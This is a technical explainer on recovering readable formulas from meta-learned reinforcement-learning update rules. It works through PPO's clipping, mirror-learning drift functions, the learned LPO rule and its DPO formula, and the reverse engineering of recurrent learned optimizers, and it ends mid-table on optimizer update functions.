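# Turning meta-learned update rules into readable formulas

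## What a meta-learned update rule is and what a formula for it would be

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. An update rule then adjusts the agent's parameters so that later actions earn more reward. People wrote almost all the update rules in common use, but since the late 2010s researchers have also trained neural networks to act as update rules. They let a network train many agents and adjust the network so that it produces better ones. The trained network is a meta-learned update rule. Some of these rules now outperform hand-written ones. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) report in *disco rl* that DiscoRL, a rule developed at Google DeepMind, outperformed many existing algorithms on a variety of benchmarks.

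A meta-learned update rule consists of a list of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights what the rule does to an agent. Several groups have therefore tried to recover a short formula that produces the same updates.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) gives a definition that covers hand-written and learned rules alike. An update rule is a mapping

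$$f(\theta, \xi, \mathcal{D}) = \Delta\theta$$

where θ stands for the agent's parameters, ξ for anything else the rule keeps (auxiliary networks, internal memory), 𝒟 for the experience so far and Δθ for the change to the parameters. The mapping usually has two stages. An objective turns experience into a single number to maximise or minimise, and an optimizer turns the gradient of that number into an actual step. A neural network can take over either stage, or both.

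### The inner loop and the outer loop

Meta-training runs one learning process inside another. The inner loop trains a fresh agent for a fixed number of updates under the current rule. The outer loop changes the rule so that the next agents end up better. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) describes this as two sets of parameters changing on two time-scales. The agent's parameters minimise an inner loss, and the meta-parameters minimise an outer loss, which they affect only through what the agent has learned. Because a rule never acts in an environment itself, it can only be evaluated through the agents it has trained, so every evaluation takes a lot of computation.

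Evolution strategies (ES) handle this by brute sampling. Write φ for the weights of the rule and F(φ) for the average score of agents after a full training run. ES adds random noise to φ many times over, trains an agent with each noisy copy, and moves φ towards the copies whose agents did well. The method rests on an identity,

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}\big(F(\phi+\sigma z)\big) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big(F(\phi+\sigma z)\,z\big),$$

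with z drawn from a standard normal distribution and σ setting the size of the noise. The right-hand side needs only final scores, so there is no need to differentiate through the agent's training. Implementations usually test each z together with −z, which makes the estimate less noisy. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, used a population of 32 for 672 generations, or about 21,500 complete training runs, which took two days on four graphics processors.

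Meta-gradients are instead computed by differentiating the outer loss back through the agent's updates. Doing this for a whole training run takes too much computation, and the gradients tend to explode or vanish, so practitioners differentiate through only a limited number of updates. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that most methods for long training runs look only one or a few updates ahead. This introduces a bias, because a change that helps over the next few updates may hurt over the next ten thousand. DiscoRL's designers still used meta-gradients, averaging them over a large population of agents that shared one rule but learned in different environments. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which applies the same procedure on a much smaller budget, the larger version of DiscoRL (Disco103) used 2,048 of Google's TPUv3 cores for 60 hours.

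With either method, the outer loop optimises a rule only for the performance of the agents it trains, so nothing in the process favours a rule that a person could follow.

### The standard rule: PPO

The learned rules that have yielded formulas most readily are variations on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), so its vocabulary is worth setting out. An agent's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The return is the sum of all the rewards the agent collects, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The advantage compares one action with the policy's usual behaviour:

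$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, and V is the expected return from s when the policy picks the action too. A positive advantage means that the action did better than the policy's average in that state. The probability ratio

$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

tracks how far the policy has moved since it collected its data. It starts at 1, and at 1.5 the new policy takes the action half as often again.

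The obvious objective is the average of r·A: make good actions likelier and bad ones rarer. Maximised without restraint, it changes the policy far too much on the strength of one batch of data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a clipped version,

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big(\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big),$$

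where clip forces r into the band from 1−ε to 1+ε, and ε, the clip width, is typically 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% likelier, raising its probability further earns nothing. The minimum makes the clip one-sided. If the policy has moved the wrong way, say by making a bad action likelier, the unclipped term applies and the objective still pushes back.

Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from this objective but aims to replace the clip.

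### Mirror learning and the drift function

Clipping looks like a trick, and for some years the only justification for it was a loose analogy with older methods that have proofs behind them. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, gave it a theory of its own. In their framework a new policy maximises its advantage minus a penalty for having moved:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{N}(\pi_{\text{old}})}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A(s,a)\big) - \mathfrak{D}(\pi\mid s)\Big)$$

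The set 𝒩 is a neighbourhood of permitted policies, which may be all of them. The penalty 𝔇 is the drift function. (The general version can weight states differently for the penalty than for the advantage.) A valid drift function meets three conditions:

1. It is never negative.
2. It is zero when the policy is unchanged.
3. Its slope is zero at that same point.

The old policy scores zero on this objective because its average advantage over itself and its drift are both zero. The policy that maximises the objective therefore scores at least zero, so its advantage is at least as large as its penalty, which gives the guarantee of improvement. The penalty's zero slope at the old policy keeps the process from getting stuck. For a very small move towards better actions, the gain is proportional to the size of the move, while the penalty grows more slowly because it starts out flat, so some small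 step raises the objective unless the policy is already optimal. From these conditions, Kuba and colleagues prove that the return never falls from one update to the next and converges to the best possible value.

PPO fits the template. Add and subtract r·A in the clipped objective, and what remains as the penalty for each sampled action is

$$f(r,A) = \text{ReLU}\big((r - \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon))\,A\big),$$

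where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Take r = 1.5, A = 1 and a clip width of 0.2. The clip brings 1.5 down to 1.2, the difference is 0.3, and the drift is 0.3. Subtracting that from r·A = 1.5 gives 1.2, the value of the clipped objective. Other cases follow the same way:

| r | A | r·A | Drift | Clipped objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
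| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

The drift is zero everywhere inside the band, so all three conditions hold.

The guarantee covers the exact maximisation, whereas a real agent takes a few gradient steps on sampled data with estimated advantages. Kuba and colleagues tested the theory only in very small environments, with one run per setting. They also use it to explain why an early variant of PPO failed. That variant penalised the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) and kept rescaling the penalty, which makes it discontinuous and so not a valid drift. This explanation fits poorly with the 2017 robotics tests, where the rescaled penalty scored 0.74 at its best setting and a fixed penalty scored 0.72.

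A drift of zero everywhere satisfies the framework's conditions, and so do infinitely many other functions, some of which presumably train agents much faster than others. Meta-learning can search among them. PPO's drift takes two numbers, r and A, and returns one, so a small network can replace it, and the outer loop can search for a better function. Lu and colleagues did this, and they called the learned rule LPO and the formula they later modelled on it DPO.

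### What kind of network it is

A drift network is a learned objective. Its output goes into a loss, automatic differentiation computes the gradient of that loss, and an ordinary optimizer uses it to update the parameters. DiscoRL also uses a learned objective, since its network defines the loss for the agent's policy and for a set of extra predictions with no meaning fixed in advance. LPG is another example. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) trained it in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* in an attempt to discover an entire update rule from data.

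A learned optimizer acts one stage later, taking the gradient and returning the parameter change. OPEN, a learned optimizer for reinforcement learning published in 2024, works on each of the agent's parameters separately. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists its inputs as the parameter's value, its gradient under the ordinary PPO objective, six running averages of past gradients, and four signals about training progress and the parameter's place in the network. Both kinds are in current use, and *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares Disco103 and OPEN with a hand-designed baseline in tasks where two agents have to cooperate.

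A formula for a learned objective has to match the network's slope more than its height, because only the slope affects the agent. Adding a constant to the objective changes nothing. A learned optimizer outputs the step itself, so it is natural to plot the step against the gradient.

Memory matters at least as much. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, sets the two cases side by side. Plain gradient descent computes each new point from the last one,

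$$y_t = y_{t-1} - \alpha\,\nabla f(y_{t-1}),$$

where α is the step size. A recurrent learned optimizer also carries a hidden state z from step to step:

$$(z_t,\, y_t) = g\big(z_{t-1},\ y_{t-1},\ \nabla f(y_{t-1})\big)$$

A network without memory always gives the same output for the same input. If it has two inputs, as a drift function does, a single heat map can show the whole function. With a dozen inputs it can't be plotted this way, but one can still sample inputs and outputs and fit a formula to them. A recurrent network may produce a large step for a gradient early in training and a small step for the same gradient later, so there is no single curve to fit until someone works out what the hidden state records. Recurrent rules also differ in how long their memory lasts. LPG processes 20 steps of experience at a time, while the original OPEN carries its state through an agent's entire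 training, which can take tens of thousands of updates.

### What counts as a formula, and why anyone wants one

Here, a closed form is a short explicit expression built from standard operations and a few constants. PPO's drift function is a closed form because it uses only one subtraction, one clip, one product, one ReLU and the constant ε. A network is also an explicit expression, but LPO's has eight inputs and 128 hidden units, so writing it out in full would take about 1,150 weights. A closed form therefore differs from a network mainly in being short, which is a matter of degree. Goldie and colleagues rated formulas from automated search as only moderately interpretable, because the search tends to fill them with constants that obscure what they do.

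The first reason people give for wanting a closed form is to understand what the rule has learned. *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (2019), which introduced an early learned objective called MetaGenRL, ended by calling for methods to analyse what such an objective had learned. Lu and colleagues looked for features of LPO that human designers could use and found some.

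A formula is also easier to prove things about. To make sure their network met the drift conditions, Lu and colleagues had to remove its bias terms and put a slightly shifted ReLU at the end. For the formula DPO, they checked the same conditions with a little algebra. A formula also takes less computation to evaluate, which matters when an optimizer runs once per parameter per update. It is easy to reuse as well, since implementing DPO only requires changing a couple of lines in an existing PPO program, with no weights to download.

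The contested reason for wanting a formula is that it might transfer better to new environments, because a short expression may be too simple to encode the quirks of the environments used in meta-training. The 2023 paper on Lion, an optimizer found by searching over programs, suggested that this is why formulas should generalise better. Goldie and colleagues compared the options directly in reinforcement learning and concluded that turning a network into a formula is unlikely to improve performance. Oh and colleagues present the network's greater flexibility as an advantage of DiscoRL over rules written as equations. If they are right, a formula for a rule of that kind would lose some of that flexibility.

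It is possible to skip the network altogether. Lion began as a program, and language models can now propose update rules directly as code. Those methods produce something readable from the start, so there is no network to translate. Where a trained network already exists, researchers have taken four routes to a formula:

- They plot the network's output over its inputs, study the shape and write down an expression that has the same features.
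- They analyse the internal state of a recurrent network, work out what it records, and describe the rule's behaviour at each state.
- They replace the network's parts one at a time with explicit expressions, and test after each replacement whether the rule still trains well.
- They run symbolic regression, an automated search over mathematical expressions, on a large sample of the network's inputs and outputs.

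## Plotting a learned drift function and fitting a formula by hand

The learned rule LPO is easy to turn into a formula because a single heat map over the probability ratio r and the advantage A shows its whole drift function. Lu and colleagues drew that map, identified two features that recurred when they repeated the training on other tasks, and wrote a short formula with the same features.

### The network

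Lu and colleagues deliberately used few inputs. States take different forms in different environments, whereas r and A exist for any agent with a stochastic policy. They also put the advantages on a common scale by normalising them in each batch, so an advantage of 1 is ordinary and one of 3 is rare. More inputs might have helped in particular applications but would have made the learned function harder to analyse.

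The network receives r and A through eight transformations. Write d for 1 − r and ℓ for log r. The inputs are d, ℓ and their squares, followed by the same four quantities multiplied by A:

$$x = \big[d,\ \ell,\ d^2,\ \ell^2,\ dA,\ \ell A,\ d^2A,\ \ell^2A\big]$$

These inputs feed a single hidden layer of 128 units with a tanh activation, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The exact choice of inputs seems not to matter much. *DPO Rebuttal*, an unsigned draft of replies to the paper's peer reviewers, describes the transformations as fairly arbitrary and reports that adding cubic terms did not help. The published paper compares several sets of inputs in shorter training runs (208 generations instead of 672), and more than one set works well.

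Each of the eight inputs contains a factor of (1 − r) or log r, so all of them are zero when the policy hasn't changed (r = 1). A layer normally adds a constant, its bias, to each weighted sum. Lu and colleagues left the biases out, so the drift is also zero at r = 1, as mirror learning requires.

The drift must also be non-negative everywhere and have zero slope at r = 1. For this the last step of the network is a shifted ReLU,

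$$x \mapsto \text{ReLU}(x - 10^{-6}),$$

which returns zero until the network's output passes one millionth. Just around r = 1 the output is smaller than that, so the drift is exactly flat there. The flat patch can be extremely narrow. If the raw output rises with a slope of 1 as r leaves 1, the patch is a millionth wide on that side, and hardly any real sample will fall inside it. The construction meets the condition in the mathematical sense, but it does little to keep the drift gentle for the small policy changes that occur in practice. Kuba and colleagues ask for no more than this, since their theory needs the drift to be differentiable only at the old policy and allows kinks elsewhere.

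### The start near PPO and the training on Ant

Lu and colleagues did not make the network learn a drift function from nothing. They added PPO's drift to the network's output before the final step:

$$f(r,A) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\tilde f(x) - 10^{-6} + \text{ReLU}\big((r-\text{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon))A\big)\Big)$$

Here f̃ is the output of the small network. Because of the PPO term, training began close to PPO and f̃ only had to learn a correction. This gave better performance and better transfer to other environments than leaving the term out. It also tested PPO itself, since the outer loop could have left the correction at zero if PPO's drift were the best available.

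The correction moved away from zero during training. Lu and colleagues trained it on Ant, a task in the Brax physics simulator in which a four-legged robot learns to move. Brax runs thousands of copies of an environment in parallel, and each inner run lasted 30 million time steps spread over 2,048 copies. They repeated the procedure on other Brax tasks and obtained functions with broadly the same features. LPO refers only to the function trained on Ant alone.

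### Why the picture shows a slope

For one sampled action, the agent maximises r·A − f(r, A), and only the slope of this quantity affects what it learns. A plot of the height could be cluttered by terms that depend on A alone, so, as *DPO Rebuttal* explains, Lu and colleagues plotted the derivative with respect to r:

$$\text{slope} = A - \frac{\partial f}{\partial r}$$

The gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is this slope multiplied by the gradient of r. The update makes the action more likely where the slope is positive and less likely where it is negative. A heat map of the slope, with r on the horizontal axis and A on the vertical axis, shows the direction and strength of the update for each combination of r and A.

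Every valid drift function gives the objective the same slope, A, at r = 1, because the drift is flat there. PPO and LPO therefore take the same first step on a new batch of experience and differ only in later steps, as the agent reuses the batch. In the Ant runs, the agent made four passes through each batch, split into 32 minibatches, for 128 gradient steps. For most of those steps, r had already moved away from 1.

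On PPO's map, the slope equals A everywhere except in the two clipped regions, where it is zero. One is at the upper right, where good actions have already become more likely, and the other is at the lower left, where bad actions have already become less likely.

### Reading LPO's map

The most surprising part of the map is the lower left (A negative, r below 1), which covers actions that did worse than average and that the agent has already made less likely. PPO stops lowering an action's probability once r falls below 1 − ε. In LPO, the slope turns positive over a large region that begins at roughly the same place, so the update raises the probability again. Lu and colleagues call this *rollback*, a term from earlier work. The ratio tends to settle near the boundary, and the agent keeps trying actions that currently look poor.

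They interpret this as protection against giving up on an action too early. But rollback only limits how fast an action's probability falls. The ratio returns to 1 with every new batch, because the policy that collected the new data becomes the old policy. An action that loses a fifth of its probability in each of ten successive batches ends up with about a tenth of what it had. Rollback gives the agent more time to find out that an action was better than it seemed, but it can't stop the agent from eventually abandoning a consistently bad one.

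The upper right of the plot (A positive, r above 1) covers good actions that the agent has already made more likely. LPO keeps raising their probability beyond the point where PPO stops, but the incentive to do so weakens gradually as r grows. It weakens fastest for the largest advantages and nearly disappears at the extremes. Lu and colleagues call this *cautious optimism*. They suggest that the most extreme advantages may come from errors by the critic, a second network that helps the agent estimate advantages.

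LPO adds a correction, learned by the outer loop, to PPO's penalty. In this region the penalty alone would cancel the whole slope, so a positive slope remains only if the correction removes part of the penalty. At the lower left, the correction has to add to the penalty.

Lu and colleagues argue that the asymmetry, which PPO's clip lacks, reflects a real difference between good and bad actions in reinforcement learning. Raising the probability of a good action may help the agent explore an action it has only just found, or it may strengthen one that already dominates. Lowering the probability of a bad action always reduces exploration.

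They also measured the entropy of the policies, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it concentrates on a few. On Ant, across ten random seeds, entropy fell during training under both rules but stayed clearly higher under LPO than under PPO. Many hand-written algorithms get this effect by adding an entropy bonus to the objective, whereas LPO got it from the drift function alone. Lu and colleagues measured entropy on only one task and did not separate the effects of rollback and cautious optimism.

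In the two remaining quadrants, the policy has moved the wrong way, making a good action less likely or a bad one more likely. PPO applies the full slope A there, while LPO's map has sharp spikes close to r = 1. The spikes appeared consistently, but adding them to the formula did not improve performance, so Lu and colleagues left them out. They suspect the spikes come from how they built the network.

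### LPO-Zero: the same search without PPO

LPO may look like a modified PPO because it began as PPO. Lu and colleagues also trained a version without the PPO term, called LPO-Zero. The paper's main text describes a network with two hidden layers of 256 units trained on five Brax tasks, but the appendix gives one hidden layer and names four tasks: Ant, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Fetch.

LPO-Zero learned a feature that resembles PPO's clipping. Its slope drops at a particular ratio, but only for negative advantages. A reviewer suggested moving this experiment to the appendix. The draft replies give a reason for keeping it in the main text, which is that two searches with different starting points reached similar objectives. This is fair evidence for the asymmetry, since LPO-Zero's starting point did not favour treating good and bad actions differently. LPO-Zero does not have the spikes, and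 it uses ReLU activations instead of tanh, which fits the idea that the spikes are an artifact of the network and play no role in learning.

LPO-Zero was a much worse training rule than LPO, although its search was far larger. The search used 350 accelerators for two days and made about 400 updates to the drift function, each from 350 pairs of complete training runs, for a total of roughly 280,000 runs. That is 13 times as many as LPO's search used. Performance was still rising at the end, so more training might have narrowed the gap. The two searches also differed in network size and number of tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the PPO start.

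### The DPO formula

To write the formula, Lu and colleagues needed a drift that leaves the slope at A when r = 1, lets it fade smoothly for good actions and reverses it for bad ones. They chose

$$f(r,A) = \text{ReLU}\big(u - c\,\tanh(u/c)\big),$$

where u and c depend on the sign of the advantage. If A is positive or zero, u = (r − 1)A and c = 2. If A is negative, u = A·log r and c = 0.6. In both cases u measures how far the policy has moved in the intended direction, and the formula subtracts from it a version that levels off. For small u the two nearly cancel, so there is hardly any penalty. For large u the second term stops growing and the penalty catches up with u.

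*DPO Rebuttal* treats the constants as part of the model of LPO. It replies to a reviewer who had asked how performance depended on them that these values were needed to reproduce LPO accurately, and that tuning them was a separate matter. Lu and colleagues do not report how far DPO's slope lies from LPO's at any point, so the evidence for the match is a comparison of two heat maps by eye. Similar returns would not by themselves show that the formula describes the network correctly.

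The drift conditions take three lines to check:

- ReLU never returns a negative number, so f is never negative.
- At r = 1 both r − 1 and log r are zero, and tanh(0) = 0, so f = 0.
- The derivative of u − c·tanh(u/c) with respect to u is tanh²(u/c), which is zero when u = 0. The slope of f at r = 1 is therefore zero for either sign of A.

DPO does not need the one-millionth shift. Near u = 0, its penalty is about u³/(3c²), which is very flat. For A = 1 and r = 1.1, the penalty is less than 0.0001.

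### Working out the slope

Take a good action that has become likelier, so that A is positive and r is above 1. Then (r − 1)A is positive, and because tanh(x) is smaller than x for positive x, the expression inside the ReLU is positive too. Differentiating with respect to r gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial r} = A\tanh^2\!\Big(\frac{(r-1)A}{2}\Big), \qquad \text{slope} = A\Big(1-\tanh^2\!\Big(\frac{(r-1)A}{2}\Big)\Big).$$

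At A = 1 and r = 1.5, tanh(0.25) is 0.245 and its square is 0.06, so DPO's slope is 0.94, while PPO's is zero. DPO's slope stays positive however large r becomes, but it shrinks, falling to 0.42 at r = 3.

As r increases, the slope shrinks sooner for actions with larger advantages. At r = 1.5, the slope is 1.79 for A = 3 and 0.94 for A = 1, but at r = 2 it is 0.54 for A = 3 and 0.79 for A = 1. The curves of slope against r for different fixed advantages therefore cross. LPO's curves also cross, and Lu and colleagues point to this as a detail that the formula reproduces.

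The formula also shows where the caution comes from. Subtracting the drift from r·A, the objective in this region simplifies to

$$A + 2\tanh\!\Big(\frac{(r-1)A}{2}\Big).$$

An unchanged policy scores A, the action's advantage. The constant 2 in DPO's formula is the most that making one good action more likely can add to the objective, whatever its advantage, measured in units of normalised advantage. Under PPO with a clip width of 0.2, the most it can add is 0.2·A. DPO's limit is much higher for ordinary advantages and is lower only when A is above 10.

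Now take a bad action that has become rarer, so that A is negative and r is below 1. Both log r and A are negative, their product is positive, and the ReLU again lets the expression through. Differentiating log r brings in a factor of 1/r:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial r} = \frac{A}{r}\tanh^2\!\Big(\frac{\log(r)A}{0.6}\Big), \qquad \text{slope} = A\Big(1-\frac{1}{r}\tanh^2\!\Big(\frac{\log(r)A}{0.6}\Big)\Big).$$

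The factor 1/r produces the rollback. Squared tanh is always below 1, so without that factor the slope could approach zero but never change sign. Dividing by an r below 1 can raise the term above 1, which makes the slope positive. At A = −1 and r = 0.5, log r is −0.693, the argument of tanh is 1.155, and the squared tanh is 0.672. Dividing by 0.5 gives 1.343, so the slope is −1 × (1 − 1.343), or about +0.34, and the update makes the bad action more likely.

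In the other two quadrants the expression inside the ReLU is negative, so the drift is zero and the slope is A. A policy that has moved the wrong way gets the full correction, as under PPO.

### Where rollback begins

The slope changes sign where tanh²(log(r)A/0.6) equals r. That equation has no tidy solution, but it is easy to solve numerically:

| Advantage | Rollback begins at r ≈ |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.41 |
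| −1 | 0.56 |
| −2 | 0.70 |
| −3 | 0.76 |

With a clip width of 0.2, PPO's boundary is a vertical line on the heat map at r = 0.8 for every advantage. DPO's boundary is a curve, with rollback beginning closer to r = 1 as the advantage becomes more negative. The curve reaches r = 0.8 only at an advantage of about −3.9.

Despite its "rollback", DPO is at first more permissive than PPO about most bad actions. With A = −1, PPO stops pushing an action's probability down once it has fallen by 20%, while DPO continues until it has fallen by 44%. DPO is stricter only beyond that point. It limits the decrease most for very bad actions, just as it limits updates for extreme advantages on the positive side.

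Writing out the objective helps here too. For a bad action with r below 1, the gain over leaving the policy unchanged is

$$0.6\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\log(r)A}{0.6}\Big) - |A|\,(r-1-\log r).$$

The tanh term rewards making the action rarer, by at most 0.6. The r − 1 − log r term is a penalty that keeps growing as r approaches zero. With A = −1, the penalty overtakes the reward at r ≈ 0.27, and below that value the objective is lower than if the policy had not changed. Averaged over the actions that the old policy takes, r − 1 − log r equals the KL divergence between the old and the new policy. DPO applies it only to bad actions that have become rarer, and weights it by how bad they were estimated to be. Lu and colleagues arrived at it by copying the shape of a learned curve, but the result is close to a penalty that people had been using for years.

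The slope grows very large for small ratios. With A = −1, it is 2.85 at r = 0.25 and about 9 at r = 0.1. The effect on the parameters stays moderate because the gradient of r is r times the gradient of the action's log-probability. Multiplying the slope by r gives A(r − tanh²(…)), which levels off at the size of the advantage as r shrinks, so a rare action gets a strong but limited push back.

### An earlier rollback, written by hand

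Three years before DPO, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proposed reversing the slope outside PPO's band, in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*. They had observed that PPO's clip stops a sample's own gradient from pushing its ratio further out, but doesn't hold the ratio in place. All the samples share one set of parameters, so gradients from other samples can still push the ratio further, as can the momentum that many optimizers build up from past gradients. On three of their six robotics tasks, over 30% of the ratios ended outside the band, and on all six the largest ratio went above 4, although the clip was supposed to hold it at 1.2.

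PPO-RB replaces the flat part of the objective with a line that slopes back towards the band. The strength of the reversal is a constant, set to 0.3 for most tasks. A second version, Truly PPO, measures the change in the policy by its KL divergence and applies the penalty only when that divergence passes a limit and the action's term in the objective has improved.

PPO-RB reverses the slope on both sides of the band, while LPO and DPO do so only for bad actions. The slopes below assume a clip width of 0.2 for PPO and PPO-RB:

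| A | r | PPO | PPO-RB | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.42 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.59 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.85 |

For bad actions, the outer loop largely rediscovered the published, hand-written PPO-RB rule, which almost agrees with DPO at A = −1 and r = 0.5. For good actions, the two rules move the policy in opposite directions. At r = 1.5, PPO-RB pulls the policy back, while DPO keeps pushing it further nearly as strongly as at the start.

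Wang and colleagues had good results with the symmetric version. Over ten seeds, PPO-RB did much better than PPO on four of six simulated robotics tasks. Its average reward on Walker2d was 3,850, compared with 3,276 for PPO. The gains on Atari games were not significant. Truly PPO did better still on Walker2d, averaging 4,085, and it reached a reward of 3,000 after 244,000 steps, while PPO needed 454,000. They concluded that, in general, performance tends to rise as the restriction on the policy gets tighter. LPO's cautious optimism doesn't fit that conclusion because it loosens the restriction on good actions.

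An argument from Wang and colleagues may help explain why loosening the limit could improve results. A limit on the ratio is harshest for actions that the policy rarely takes. With a clip width of 0.2, an action with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before the incentive to raise it disappears, but an action with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. If the best action starts out rare, the agent may never learn to take it. They used this to explain PPO-RB's weak results on Atari, where tightening the limit may have made the problem worse. DPO weakens the limit in this case, since a rare action that does well still gets 42% of its original push after its probability has tripled. The published comparisons described here don't include a direct test of PPO-RB against DPO, and neither paper tests rollback on the negative side alone, so it is still unclear which half of DPO accounts for its results.

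### How DPO performed

Lu and colleagues compared PPO, LPO and DPO on eight Brax tasks, seven of which were not used to train LPO. Each curve averages ten seeds. LPO and DPO beat PPO on most of the tasks and varied less from run to run, and DPO matched LPO. On Ant, the entropy of DPO's policy also stayed well above that of PPO's. These results support the reading of the heat map, because the two features are the only details of LPO that DPO keeps.

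Lu and colleagues did not tune DPO. For all three rules, they used the hyperparameters (settings such as the number of passes over each batch) that Brax's developers had chosen for PPO separately for each task. LPO therefore transferred to new hyperparameter settings as well as to new tasks. They did add advantage normalisation to Brax's PPO because it improved performance on most tasks. The draft replies suggest that a tuned DPO would do better still, but no experiment tests this.

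Lu and colleagues then tested the algorithms on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games whose screens and button presses have little in common with controlling a robot's joints. They tuned the hyperparameters for PPO and reused them for LPO and DPO, again with ten seeds, and presented the results as learning curves with almost no commentary. They made stronger claims in a later entry for an award for machine-made results that rival human ones. There they wrote that their method significantly outperforms PPO on both the robotics tasks and the Atari-like games, and that DPO could plausibly become the next standard algorithm in deep reinforcement learning.

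### Does it work outside one codebase?

The published paper acknowledges that the outer loop optimises a drift function for agents trained by one particular program, so the function may exploit details of that program. LPO was learned inside Brax's PPO, whose designers made many choices to save running time rather than experience. The seven new Brax tasks don't test for this because they all run on the same code.

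*DPO Rebuttal* describes a test that the DPO team ran after a reviewer asked for experiments in other domains where PPO is known to work. The team reimplemented the formula in PyTorch, a different programming framework, and ran it in MuJoCo, an older and widely used physics simulator. The draft says the formula "did not work that well", at least with PPO's hyperparameters. It suggests that more tuning might help, or that the outer loop may have found a rule that suits one implementation, much as Brax's PPO works poorly in MuJoCo. The draft gives no scores, and the published paper keeps the general warning but leaves out the experiment.

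This result is in tension with the award entry, which argues that DPO had beaten an earlier human achievement. The entry notes that PPO's original results came from MuJoCo versions of the same tasks, and that Brax's versions were designed to be very similar. If the tasks are so similar, DPO's trouble in MuJoCo suggests that the surrounding code made the difference, which is the risk described in the paper's own caveat. The evidence is thin because it comes from an informal trial reported in a draft, but that is the only reported trial of DPO outside the team's own setup.

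Independent tests would settle the matter, but there don't seem to be any. Goldie and colleagues came closest in 2025. They retrained LPO on Ant and on MinAtar and distilled it by automated search, but their comparison left out DPO, which they describe as a manual distillation of LPO. Their work was also not wholly independent, since Foerster is an author of both papers.

Another doubt about DPO is whether one fixed curve is enough throughout training. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) kept the drift network's eight original inputs and added a copy of each, multiplied by the fraction of the agent's training completed. All sixteen inputs are zero at r = 1, so the drift is still zero there. After meta-training on MinAtar's Space Invaders, the new version outperformed LPO on environments it had not seen. Jackson and colleagues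 found that the learned objectives changed how tightly they limited the ratio as training went on. A formula for such a rule would need a variable for time in addition to r and A, the only two variables in DPO.

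## Reading a recurrent optimizer through its internal state

Jackson and colleagues gave their network information about how far training had progressed as an input. A recurrent optimizer instead stores information about the past in a hidden state, which is a list of unlabelled numbers. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues trained four such optimizers and worked out much of what their hidden states stored. They adapted a method for analysing recurrent networks that Sussillo and Omri Barak had published in 2013, and that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had since used on language-processing networks.

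### Update functions

An optimizer with memory has two parts, a rule for changing its state and a readout that turns the state into a step:

$$h^{k+1} = F(h^k, g^k), \qquad x^{k+1} = x^k + w^\top h^{k+1}$$

Here x is one parameter of the model in training, gᵏ is its gradient at step k, h is its hidden state, F is the network and w is a list of readout weights. Each parameter has its own hidden state, but all parameters share F and w. Hand-written optimizers fit the same template. In momentum, for example, which keeps moving in the direction of recent gradients, h is a single number, the velocity.

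To see what an optimizer does at a given moment, hold h fixed and vary the gradient. The step then depends on one number:

$$\Delta x(g) = w^\top F(h, g)$$

This curve is the update function. The curves that Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted were nearly straight in the middle and bent at the ends, so they summarised each one by its steepness at zero gradient, the effective learning rate:

$$\eta(h) = -\left.\frac{\partial\,\Delta x}{\partial g}\right|_{g=0}$$

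The minus sign makes the rate positive, since an optimizer normally moves a parameter against its gradient.

Familiar hand-written methods have recognisable update functions. In the table, α is the learning rate, β and γ are constants that set how fast old information fades, v is the velocity, and s is a running average of squared gradients.

| Optimizer | Step | Update function |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent (SGD) | −αg | A straight line with slope −α |
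| SGD with gradient clipping | −α·clip(g, −c, c) | The same line, flat beyond the threshold c |
| Momentum | βv − αg | The same line, shifted up or down by the velocity |
| RMSProp | −αg/√(γs + (1−γ)g²) | A curve that is less steep when recent gradients have been large |

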